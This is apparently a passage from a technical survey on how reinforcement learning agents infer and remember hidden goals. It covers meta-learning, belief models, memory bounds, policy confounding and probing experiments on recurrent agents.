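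The experiment by Duan and colleagues most similar to the junction used *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, each with a fixed but unknown probability of paying out. The five-visit junction is a bandit with two arms, exactly one of which always pays. With 5 arms and 10 choices, the trained network earned 6.7 on average, compared with 5.0 for choosing at random and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 choices, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it matched the method's performance, so the network could carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found for it.

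They also tested navigation from images. The agent had two attempts to find a target in a small maze, with the maze and target unchanged between attempts. In the best training run, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps on the first attempt to 39.1 on the second. In 91.7% of new mazes, the second path was no longer than the first, but the agent occasionally forgot where the target was and searched for it again. Results also varied greatly with the network's starting weights, so a designer should not expect these figures from a single training run.

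### Keeping an explicit belief

The RL² network does not output its inferences about the goal separately; they are mixed with everything else in its internal state. A designer can instead have the agent maintain a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible goal, and have the policy use it to choose actions. At the junction, the probability that the food is on the right starts at 0.1 and rises to 1 after the agent goes left and gets no reward.

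Evidence is usually less decisive. Suppose that the food is in a dispenser that works on only 80% of visits. After $k$ unrewarded trips to the left, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right}\mid k\text{ failures})=\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+p\times0.2^{k}}.$$

With $p=0.9$, this probability rises from 0.1 to 0.36 and then 0.74, so the agent should turn right after two failures. With $p=0.99$, it rises from 0.01 to 0.05, 0.20 and 0.56, so the agent should turn right after three. An agent that has perfectly learned the training frequencies for $p=0.99$ will waste three of its five visits whenever the food is on the right. This hardly matters in training, but it matters a great deal if deployment reverses the frequencies. If the food was never on the right in training, the starting belief is zero, and no number of failures can raise it.

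Outside toy problems, agents can rarely calculate such beliefs exactly. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, trained a recurrent network to approximate them. An *encoder* reads the states, actions and rewards so far, $\tau_{:t}$, and produces a probability distribution $q$ over a short list of numbers $m$ that describes the task. The policy receives the current state and this distribution, including how uncertain it is:

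$$a_t\sim\pi\big(\cdot\mid s_t,\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\big).$$

During training, a second network, the *decoder*, tries to predict the states and rewards of the whole series $\tau$ from $m$. The encoder learns by maximising

$$\mathbb E_{q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau\mid m)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\big\|\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

The first term is high when $m$ supports good predictions, including predictions of future events. The second term penalises changes to the belief, so the belief should change only when new evidence improves the predictions enough. The network does not need a label identifying the task it is in.

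In a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden goal, the trained agent searched systematically. The decoder's predicted chance of a reward fell to zero in cells the agent had visited, and once the agent found the goal, its uncertainty almost vanished. By its third run in the same grid, it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. An ideal Bayesian agent needed two runs. An agent that repeatedly picked a possible location and walked straight there needed six, because it kept crossing cells it had already ruled out.

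Zintgraf and colleagues note that removing the decoder and its training objective from their method leaves RL². On simulated robots that had to discover, for example, whether to run forwards or backwards, only these two of the tested methods adapted within the first run. RL² scored lower on one of the tasks and learned more slowly and less stably. Predicting future rewards apparently helps a network learn to infer the task. At the junction, a decoder could learn that one unrewarded trip to the left predicts another, even while the policy always goes left. It would need some trips to the right to learn that the food is on the right.

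An explicit belief depends on the training tasks as much as an implicit one does. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that in unfamiliar tasks the inference will be wrong, and the policy may not act appropriately on a belief that never arose in training. They suggest that large errors in the decoder's predictions could reveal when this happens. That might work if the corridor gained a third arm, but it would be harder to detect that the food's frequencies had been reversed, because an unrewarded trip to the left also happened in a tenth of training episodes.

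### What a successful agent has to remember

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of the intuition that an agent needs memory if it must act differently in situations that look the same. The agent in the paper knows its goal but not its *domain*, a hidden fact that determines what its actions do. The junction fits this setup if the goal is always "reach the food" and the domain is the side, which determines which arm leads there. Turning left then leads to the food in one domain and to an empty end in the other, while reaching the food earns the same reward in both.

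The theorem applies when two domains share a state in which they require different actions. In each domain, the right actions must be better than all others by at least a gap $\Delta$. Every near-optimal policy must reach the shared state at some time $t$ with probability at least $\rho$. The times may differ between the domains. Rewards lose value with delay by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If the agent's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in *each* domain, the distributions of its memory in that state, $M$ and $M'$, satisfy

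$$\mathrm{TV}(M,M')\ge1-\eta-\eta',\qquad \eta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t}\Delta},\qquad \eta'=\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t'}\Delta}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

In the proof, each wrong action loses the agent at least $\Delta$, discounted by $\gamma^t$, and the agent is in the shared state with probability at least $\rho$. An agent that loses no more than $\varepsilon$ overall can therefore choose wrongly there with probability at most $\eta$. So the agent takes the first domain's right actions with probability at least $1-\eta$ in the first domain and at most $\eta'$ in the second. The policy chooses actions using only its memory and its goal, so its behaviour can't differ between the domains by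 more than its memory does.

Suppose the junction agent passes the lamp in the corridor and has to turn ten steps after the start, with $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho=1$ and $\Delta=1$. Then $\gamma^{10}\approx0.904$, and the bound is as follows:

| Shortfall $\varepsilon$ in each domain | $\eta$ | Minimum distance between memories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.221 | 0.56 |
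| 0.45 | 0.498 | 0.00 |

A distance of 0.89 means that, if the two sides were equally likely, someone who knew both distributions could name the correct side from the agent's memory at the junction about 94% of the time.

The theorem also limits how well goal-blind policies can do. Without a lamp, the memory has the same distribution whichever side the food is on, so the distance is zero and $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.45. Tossing a coin loses exactly half of the available 0.904 whichever side the food is on. "Always left" loses all of it when the food is on the right and nothing when it is on the left.

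However, the theorem does not imply that every well-trained agent remembers. It applies only to agents that get a good return in every domain, whereas training usually maximises an average. If the food is on the left in 99% of episodes, an agent that ignores the lamp is within 0.01 of the best average return before discounting. But its return is zero whenever the food is on the right, so it fails any useful version of the theorem's condition.

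The theorem's bound also includes losses the agent could not avoid. In the five-visit episode, the switching policy loses a whole reward on its first visit when the food is on the right. With $\Delta=1$, this loss makes the bound vacuous, even though the agent's memory on the second visit identifies the side perfectly. Counting losses only from the second visit onwards fixes this. The policy then loses nothing, so by the same argument its memories for the two sides must be completely distinct.

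Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent could see whether its goal was the upper or the lower endpoint, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" actions were swapped. It could find out whether they were swapped by trying one at the fork and seeing which way it moved. Each step carried a penalty of 0.01. The success rates below are averages over eight seeds.

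| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.19 |
| Last three observations and two actions | 0.88 |
| Recurrent memory of observations | 0.75 |
| Recurrent memory of observations and actions | 0.78 |
| Current observation and a label for the domain | 1.00 |
| Recurrent memory and a label for the domain | 0.78 |

The memoryless agent did worse than the 0.5 it could have earned by picking an action and sticking to it. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals at the fork, which made the agent hesitate there or retreat until time ran out. The recurrent agents did much better but still failed in about a quarter of episodes. Inferring the domain was probably not the main obstacle, because a recurrent agent given the domain as a label did no better than one that had to infer it.

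They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the domain from a network's activations. It did no better than chance when agents first arrived at the fork, but reached 97–100% accuracy on later visits for the agents with memory. This agrees with the theorem's reasoning but does not test the bound, which concerns a moment that every near-optimal policy reaches. In ForkWorld that moment is the first arrival, when no agent can know the domain.

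### How much to remember, and for how long

An agent does not have to remember everything it has seen. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, calculate the least memory an agent needs to reproduce a given expert's behaviour. Their agents learn by imitation, not from rewards, but the calculation applies to any behaviour that designers fix in advance.

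In their main example, a robot sees an early cue that shows which side of an object to grasp and which of two slots to put it in. It waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it. Each fact has two equally likely values, so each takes one bit to store. During the waits, the robot does the same thing whatever the cue was, so its current action requires no memory. But it still needs to store 2 bits until the grasp, 1 bit from then until the placement, and 0 afterwards.

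The general rule concerns which histories can share a memory state. Two histories with the same current observation can do so if they call for the same action now, and continue to call for the same actions after anything that could happen next in both cases. When this rule sorts the histories into consistent groups $\Gamma_t$, the minimum memory at time $t$ is

$$H(\Gamma_t\mid O_t),$$

the uncertainty about the group that remains once the agent has its current observation $O_t$.

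An agent can therefore forget a fact after its last use, or earlier if it will observe the fact again before the next use. At the junction with a lamp at the start of the corridor, the agent must remember the lamp's colour until it turns. If a second lamp just before the turn repeats the colour, the agent can forget the first one immediately. In the five-visit episode, the agent has nothing to remember before its first visit, and must then remember the side until its last turn.

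Because $H$ is an average, it is lower for predictable goals. A perfectly accurate lamp carries 1 bit if the food is on either side equally often, 0.47 bits if the food is on the left in 90% of episodes, and 0.08 bits if it is there in 99%. The agent needs two distinct memory states in all three cases. $H$ can therefore be small even when the agent needs that distinction to succeed in the rare episodes.

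Hidden facts that never affect the expert's choices don't add to the memory a task requires. In one task, an object could have any of up to 512 masses, but the expert's decisions did not depend on its mass. The required memory during the grasp was therefore 0 bits, and the trained network kept only 0.03 bits when there were 512 possible masses.

A longer delay doesn't require more memory, but it makes learning to retain information harder. On a standard memory test with a delay of 100 steps, none of 32 training runs learned to retain two or three bits reliably. Spare capacity helped in another task, where storing three bits requires at least eight memory states. None of 24 runs succeeded with exactly eight states, but 23 of 24 succeeded with 24 states. Li and colleagues also improved learning by training the network to predict the expert's later actions. In a task with image inputs, this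 raised the number of successful runs on held-out seeds from zero to six out of eight. As with Duan and colleagues' bandits, a network may fail to learn to retain the necessary information even when it has the capacity to do so.

### When nothing informative reaches the agent

Memory can't help on a single visit without a lamp, because the agent's history then contains no evidence about the goal. Sometimes the evidence is available but the agent has learned not to look for it. Suppose the agent can look through a window before its only visit, but doing so reduces its reward by 0.2. If the food is on the left in 90% of training episodes, looking earns 0.8 and always turning left earns 0.9 on average, so a well-trained agent never looks. If the frequencies are reversed in deployment, looking would still earn 0.8, but the agent keeps turning left and earns 0.1 on average. Even an ideal Bayesian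 agent would make this mistake if its beliefs came from the training frequencies, because it gathers information only when it expects doing so to increase its total reward.

Another danger is that evidence available in training may be missing in deployment. Designers can calculate rewards in a simulator but may be unable to measure them in the real world. If they keep the reward input and set it to 0, the agent receives what looks like a record of constant failure.

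What the agent does next depends on details that training never tested. For example, it could have learned to change arms after every unrewarded visit, or to go right for the rest of the five-visit episode if the first visit was unrewarded. With a working reward input, both rules produce the same behaviour and earn 4.9 in training. If the input is stuck at 0 and the food is still on the left in 90% of episodes, an agent following the first rule alternates between the arms and earns 2.9 on average. Under the second rule, it goes left once and right four times, and earns 1.3 on average. "Always left" would have earned 4.5.

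The agent might avoid this if it can see whether there is food at the end of the arm. But the sight of food always matched the reward in training, so the network may have learned to use only the easier signal, as in CoinRun.

### Habits that replace memory

An agent with a memory can also receive a clear goal signal but gradually stop using it because the agent's own behaviour has made the signal redundant. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*.

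The clearest example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal to reach. It then has to cross the maze without seeing the signal again. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent receives its last ten observations at every step, so it does not need a recurrent network to remember the colour.

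At first, the agent has to remember the signal's colour to find the right goal at the far end. As it improves, it settles on an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. Its location then shows which signal it received, so it can find the right goal without remembering anything.

To test whether this had happened, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. The ice did not change the signal or the correct goal, and the agent could have reached the same places in the original maze by taking a different route. For agents trained with PPO, return in the icy maze rose early in training and then fell once they had committed to their preferred paths, even though they continued to do well without ice.

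To investigate the cause, the researchers reversed the colour in the agent's stored observations and measured how much its choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, the colour strongly influenced choices near the end of the upper path. After 100,000 steps, it influenced them only at the start. The colour was still in the agents' inputs, so they were not goal-blind, but they had learned to ignore it after their first move.

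Suau and colleagues define policy confounding with the *do-operator* from causal inference, which describes setting a variable directly instead of observing the value it happens to take. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the agent's history that it uses. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action, the expected reward changes when we place the agent there ourselves:

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\ne R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a).$$

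The definition also covers the same mismatch in what happens next. In the maze, an agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always earns 1, but if someone puts it there regardless of the signal, it may earn 1 or lose 1.

In CoinRun, the designers built the misleading correlation into the training levels. In this maze, location and colour are unrelated until the agent's own routes connect them, so a designer who inspected only the environment would not find the proxy.

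An agent with only the memory it needs to reproduce an expert's behaviour can have the same weakness. Li and colleagues calculate this minimum using only the histories that the expert produces. If the expert always takes the upper path for green and the lower path for purple, the agent can infer the colour from its location after the first step, so it needs no memory. An agent without memory would imitate the expert perfectly but fail on the ice.

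Broader experience can prevent the habit. DQN agents train on a store of past experiences. They coped with the ice when the store held 100,000 experiences, including many from early exploration, but did worse there when it held only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also worked in this maze, but not in Key2Door, where the agent must fetch a key from one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. In training, the agent always starts near the key, so it learns that being near the door means it has the key. When it starts near the door instead, it tries to open the door without the key.

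The size of the training updates matters too. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, compares updates weighted by $Q$, the return expected after an action, with updates weighted by the *advantage*, which subtracts the average value $V$ of all the situations that the agent treats as the same:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(\Phi(s)).$$

In a version of Key2Door where the agent can observe whether it has the key, suppose it ignores this observation and chooses the best action 90% of the time. It has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the door. Moving towards the door has a $Q$ of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so weighting updates by $Q$ produces no update from a failed attempt. The corresponding advantages are 0.006 and −0.994, so with advantage weighting, a rare failure produces an update more than 150 times as large as a routine success. This pushes the network to take account of the key.

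PPO normally uses advantages, yet its agents still formed habits in the earlier experiments. Suau attributes this to a common step that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. If a batch contains only routine successes, their advantages are all tiny, and rescaling makes them large. Without this step, PPO agents performed well in the altered versions of all three test environments, including the icy maze. Larger batches, which are more likely to include a rare failure, helped agents trained on $Q$ in two environments but made little difference in the icy maze. All three are small gridworlds that Suau and colleagues had designed to produce the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

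## Whether trained recurrent agents learn the hidden state

Yamin and colleagues proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in every domain must remember which domain it is in, but training need not produce such an agent. Allchin designed tasks that show when training does. Researchers can calculate the best possible score on each task and know the hidden state at every step, so they can check separately whether an agent earns reward and whether its network keeps track of the state.

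### Steering a parity counter

In the parity task, an episode is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the finished string contains an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. At each step, there is a 0.5 probability that the agent chooses the next symbol; otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent observes every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain, but not whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

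In the parity task, the goal is the same in every episode and the agent can work out the hidden state by counting, so that state differs from a hidden goal. The parity agent has to update its count at every step, whereas a junction agent with a lamp only has to remember one colour.

The best possible return comes from working backwards. Let $V(q,r)$ be the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, and let $c$ be the probability that the agent controls a step. If symbol $a$ moves the automaton from $q$ to $\delta(q,a)$, then

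$$V(q,r)=c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1)+(1-c)\,\operatorname{mean}_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1),$$

where $V(q,0)$ is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. With one step left on parity, an agent that knows the count succeeds for certain if it controls the step and half the time if it doesn't. That gives $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$ from either state. Since both states are worth the same at that point, earlier choices make no difference, and the best return is 0.75 for strings of any length.

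Allchin divides an agent's success rate by this best rate to get its *normalised reward*. Random play on parity succeeds half the time and so scores $0.5/0.75\approx0.67$, which means an agent with this score has learned nothing useful.

The second measurement uses a linear probe that predicts the true state from the network's activations while the agent plays. Its score, the *probe gap*, is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Subtracting this baseline would matter at the junction too, where a probe that always answered "left" would be right in 90% of episodes.

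For the third measurement, Allchin trains the same kind of network on random strings labelled with the true state. If the network learns the state, the architecture can represent it, and any failure to represent it after reinforcement learning comes from the training. A GRU, a common type of recurrent network, tracked parity perfectly on strings up to four times as long as its training strings. A network limited to the last few symbols did no better than chance on the longer strings.

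### Weak and strong training

Allchin compared A2C, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with PPO. Besides parity, the table includes a three-state counter that tracks the remainder when the string is read as a binary number and divided by three. The agents are GRUs, and each figure in the A2C and PPO rows is an average over five or ten seeds.

| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Three-state counter: reward | Three-state counter: probe gap |
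|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | about 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, five times longer | 0.67 | +0.02 | 0.95 | +0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |

Longer A2C training solved the counter but made no difference on parity. PPO did better on parity, but its score of 0.79 was only a little over a third of the way from random play to the best score. A version of PPO that gave more credit to later steps had a probe gap of +0.20, compared with +0.48 for the supervised network.

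According to Allchin's abstract, weakly trained agents earn reward while the probe stays at chance. On these two tasks, however, they earned hardly more than random play. They had failed to learn the task, so we need not assume they had found a shortcut.

Allchin's PPO results showed that reward at the end of an episode can teach an agent the hidden state, contrary to an early reading of the A2C results. The hypotheses and decision rule for this comparison were fixed in advance. The form of the reward still matters. Adding a reward at every step, calculated from the true state, raised the probe gap on parity to +0.30. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Christensen, 2026) similarly found that frequent rewards could replace an exploration bonus only if they directly supervised the memory the task required.

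### Why permutation automata are hard

Parity is a *permutation automaton*, which means that no symbol takes two different states to the same state. A 1 swaps even and odd, and a 0 leaves them unchanged. By contrast, in a two-state automaton whose state is the last symbol, a 0 leads to the accepting state from either state, so an agent can play perfectly by always choosing 0, without knowing the state.

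No symbol works like that in a permutation automaton. Once random symbols have made all the states equally likely, any fixed sequence of choices leaves them equally likely. The agent therefore can't beat random play until its choices depend on the symbols it has observed.

This makes it hard for learning to start. Suppose the parity agent controls the last symbol. Let $\rho$ measure how well its memory matches the true count and $\kappa$ how closely its choice follows its memory, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its chance of success is

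$$J=\frac{1+\rho\kappa}{2},\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\rho}=\frac{\kappa}{2},\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\kappa}=\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

Both quantities are near zero in an untrained agent. Improving the memory doesn't increase reward while the agent ignores it, and using the memory doesn't help while it contains no information about the count.

Allchin's own analysis concerns the credit that reaches early actions. If the agent does not yet react to later symbols, a single random symbol after its action makes an even and an odd count equally likely at the end. The final reward then contains no information about whether the action was good. For a permutation automaton with $|Q|$ states, the expected learning signal for an action with $s$ steps still to come is at most

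$$B\sqrt{|Q|}\,\big(c+(1-c)\sigma\big)^s.$$

Here $B$ limits the size of the policy's gradient, and $\sigma$ is the largest share of the difference between states that can remain after one random symbol. On parity $\sigma=0$, so with $c=0.5$ and ten steps remaining the last factor is about 0.001. On a five-state counter $\sigma\approx0.81$ and the factor is 0.37. This limit need not hold once the agent has begun to react to the symbols, so the result describes an obstacle early in training and does not prove that parity is unlearnable.

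To test whether the property predicts failure, Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 new, randomly generated automata with three to seven states. The supervised networks could represent the state in all of them. An automaton failed the probe if the average recovery of its state was below 0.5. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed (the abstract has 89, but the detailed results add up to 86), as did 20 of the other 50. The property is therefore a useful warning, but many automata without it also fail.

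Permutation automata also occur in real software. One example is the rule for checking the last digit of a product barcode. The probe stayed at chance for agents trained on this rule. Allchin also extracted automata from the logs of seven real processes, such as hospital billing and procurement. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven.

A goal that stays fixed for a whole episode is more like those seven. To remember a lamp's colour, an agent has to keep one fact in memory, and PPO agents learned a task of this form even when they had to remember the fact for a long time. So the difficulty with parity is a poor guide to how hard it is to remember a hidden goal.

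### Few of the failures were competent

Agents rarely earned high reward without learning the hidden state, so these results do not show many agents scoring well while pursuing the wrong goal. Of the 106 automata that failed the probe, only two had a normalised reward of 0.85 or more, and the median was 0.48.

We should expect this for permutation automata, because an agent that ignores the history can do no better than random play once the states are equally likely. These agents lack the competence that every definition of goal misgeneralisation requires. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for competence in their mouse agents by also measuring how well each agent achieved the proxy goal, which they never used in training. A similar check on Allchin's agents would require specifying a shortcut and measuring how closely each agent follows it.

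Even the two high-scoring cases would not establish that an agent had the wrong goal, because the best action in those tasks might rarely depend on the full state. Allchin partly addressed this by merging states that always have the same value and the same best actions, which changed none of the 106 verdicts. However, that test cannot exclude every distinction between states that an agent could do without.

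### Three diagnoses

You can't tell from low reward why an agent failed. In nine of Allchin's tasks, agents fell clearly short of the best score, but their probe gaps ranged from +0.03 to +0.65. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point that one can identify an agent's goal from its behaviour only under strong assumptions, including that everything is observable. Combining Allchin's measurements with an experiment that edits the network's activations can separate three kinds of failure.

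| What happened to the information | Supervised network finds it in the agent's inputs | Probe finds it in the trained agent | Editing it changes the action as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | No | No | – |
| It arrived, but the agent did not encode it | Yes | No | – |
| The agent encoded it but did not use it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent encoded and used it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

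A failed supervised test is good evidence that the information never reached the agent only if the network had enough capacity and data. On the barcode task, 10,000 examples were too few, but with 104,000 the network identified the state perfectly. A researcher who stopped at 10,000 might have blamed the architecture. It is safer to rely on knowledge of how the environment works, as we can at the junction without a lamp.

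The timing of a probe's success can also help explain why it failed earlier. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes recurrent agents that exchange messages about private states with three possible values. A probe for the partner's state was right 33% of the time before any messages, which is chance, and 99.9% of the time after two rounds. The same network encoded the partner's state as soon as messages supplied it, so the early failure reflected missing information.

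If a supervised network can recover the hidden state from the agent's observations but a probe of the trained agent cannot, that is evidence that the agent received the information but did not encode it. Designers can then try to make the state easier to learn. Allchin did this on a five-state counter by adding an input that revealed the true state on 10% of steps, so the agent only had to track what had happened since it last observed the state.

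| Training on the five-state counter | Normalised reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| State revealed on 10% of steps | 0.90 | +0.38 |
| The same, with a prediction loss | 0.93 | +0.47 |
| An added symbol that leaves the state unchanged | 0.89 | +0.27 |

The *prediction loss* trains the network to predict the extra input as well as to earn reward. Most of the improvement in reward came from the extra input, but the loss helped more on strings longer than the training strings, raising reward from 0.61 to 0.80. Predicting the next symbol did not help an agent without the extra input, because the symbols do not depend on the state.

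A network trained for prediction can learn to track an automaton's state. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), a separate predictor network supplies the memory. A linear classifier recovered the automaton's state from that memory with over 99% accuracy in two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. Accuracy in a grid world averaged 94% but varied considerably.

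The last row of the table shows that reward can be a misleading measure of whether an agent has learned the hidden state. Adding a symbol that let the agent "hold" an accepting state made the task easier to control. The agent's reward then almost matched that of the agents that observed the state, but the probe recovered much less of the state.

**Some agents encoded the hidden state but did not use it.** On a task that rewards strings ending in 1000, the probe gap was +0.62, but the normalised reward was only 0.41. To test whether agents use a state that a probe can read, Allchin edited the activations as if the state were different and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed accordingly. On a similar task that rewards strings ending in 101, it did so in 4–47% of cases, depending on the seed, compared with 4–7% for random edits of the same size. Two of the five seeds were no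 better than random edits, so those two agents can fairly be described as encoding the state without using it. The other three used the state to some extent but still played badly.

Allchin trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a seven-state counter with PPO. In most runs, the reward rose close to the best possible and then collapsed. One collapsed model had a normalised reward of 0.06, well below random play, but a probe still identified the state with 78% balanced accuracy, where chance was at most 20%.

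### What a linear probe cannot show

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed features that a probe relied on and checked whether the model's output changed. The effect was much larger when the model also relied on those features than when only the probe did.

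A probe may recover the hidden state even if the agent did not learn it in training. A recurrent network with random weights mixes its past inputs together, and a powerful enough probe can often separate them. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) found in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* that they could map the activations of untrained recurrent layers closely onto the ideal beliefs for a task. Researchers should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the agent for comparison.

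The agent's own behaviour can also inflate a probe's accuracy. In Suau and colleagues' icy maze, a probe could infer the signal's colour from the agent's path long after the agent had stopped using the colour. Allchin guarded against this by feeding the trained networks random strings, which lowered recovery of the state on the five-state counter from 0.48 to 0.26.

A linear probe can also fail when the information is present, because it can only find information that lies along a direction in the activations. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) shows that small GRUs, with 48 or 64 units, can store a sequence in layers that no single direction captures. Larger GRUs used linear codes. Allchin repeated the classification with a nonlinear probe, and 103 of the 106 failures remained. A nonlinear code is therefore an unlikely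 explanation for most of them, although a different probe might still find one.

Probes and interventions can give conflicting results, even within one network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations that represent the objects changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count in them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

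Some critics doubt that probing can find goals at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that many different networks can realise the same goal. It reports an experiment in which up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and a classifier given their weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is a fair objection to looking for a universal signature of a goal, but it has less force against Allchin's method, which fits a new probe to each agent's activations to detect a state the researcher has already defined.

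### Probing agents that have to find their goal

Kuo and colleagues studied a task much closer to the hidden-goal case. An agent moves a cart along a track towards a target at one of its ends. It observes its position, and its reward is a noisy measure of its distance from the target, so it has to infer which end has the target. An RL² agent and an agent with an added prediction loss, similar to VariBAD, both came close to the best possible return.

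The researchers then tested whether each agent's internal states were equivalent to the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian agent by learning mappings in both directions, since equivalent states should each determine the other. The RL² agent failed this test because its recurrent state could differ between histories that justify the same belief, so the state was not a compact summary of what the agent needed to know. This is a less serious failure than not knowing where the target is, and the agent still reached the target.

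In another task, an agent chooses between two doors, one with a tiger behind it, and can give up some reward to listen for clues. When the clues became more reliable than in training, the agent trained with the prediction loss scored −15.9 on average and the RL² agent scored −25.6. This suggests that better representations generalise better, although the prediction loss may have helped in other ways.

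RL² had more trouble when it had to seek out the information. In a bandit task, one of ten arms gave much more reward than the rest, and an eleventh revealed which one it was. The RL² agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first but then did not consistently use what it revealed. Poor encoding is at least as likely an explanation as a failure to use encoded information, because Kuo and colleagues found no clear representation of the best arm's identity in the layer they examined.

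*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) reported that agents whose internal states carried more information about the ideal belief earned higher returns. Allchin later found only a weak relationship between this information and returns across tasks. The two results are compatible, because tracking the state can help an agent within a task even if some tasks need it much less than others.

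*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a recurrent agent uses what it has learned about its surroundings. The agents in the study explored mazes while seeing only the nine squares around them, and typically took about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route. An agent that started with the internal state of one that had already learned the maze needed only about 50 steps.

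They then kept only the components of that state that correlated most strongly with the agent's route and randomised the rest. The agent still needed about 50 steps. When they randomised just those components instead, it again needed about 250. The memory therefore contained information that the agent used to reach the goal, although the experiment does not show whether that information was about the goal's location or the route to it.

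*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar intervention on a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Edits based on trained probes made the agent follow a route chosen by the researchers in 90–99% of cases, against about 30% for random probes. Edits to the agent's plans for the boxes were less reliable. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), a decoder could read a foraging agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future from its recurrent state. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports that the direction of the goal is readable from a transformer's activations.

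The same kind of experiment would work at the five-visit junction. A researcher could save an agent's internal state after an unrewarded trip to the left and copy it into an agent about to make its first visit. If the second agent goes right, but goes left when the copied state comes from a rewarded trip to the left, the memory affects which way it turns. To show that the memory holds the food's side and not just a habit of switching arms, the researcher would also need states saved after trips to the right.

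## Inferring the goal from examples set by others

An agent can also learn a hidden goal by watching someone who already knows it. Suppose the junction has no window or lamp, but a guide who knows where the food is walks ahead of the agent. The guide's turn is then a goal signal, and an agent that follows it earns full reward as long as the guide is right.

The sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues tested relies on such a guide. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) built it to learn a route from another player within a single episode, as they describe in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*.

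### A hidden order and a partner who knows it

At the start of each episode, the environment scatters several coloured spheres over a simulated landscape and picks a circular order at random. The agent has to visit the spheres in that order, in either direction, and keep repeating it until the episode ends. It always earns a reward of 1 for the first sphere it enters. After that, it earns 1 for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each incorrect one, and an incorrect sphere becomes the starting point for a new attempt. With $n$ spheres, a random order is correct with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is 1 in 12 for five spheres.

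The agent perceives the spheres, the obstacles and its partner through a simulated laser scanner, but it cannot directly observe the order in which to enter the spheres. In training, the partner is a scripted bot that always follows the correct order. The agent can learn the order by watching the bot, or by entering spheres and using its reward input to tell which ones are correct.

The partner is useful only because the agent cannot see the order. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* includes a short proof that an agent that observed every relevant fact and stored a separate value for each situation would learn nothing from its partner.

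### Following, remembering and working alone

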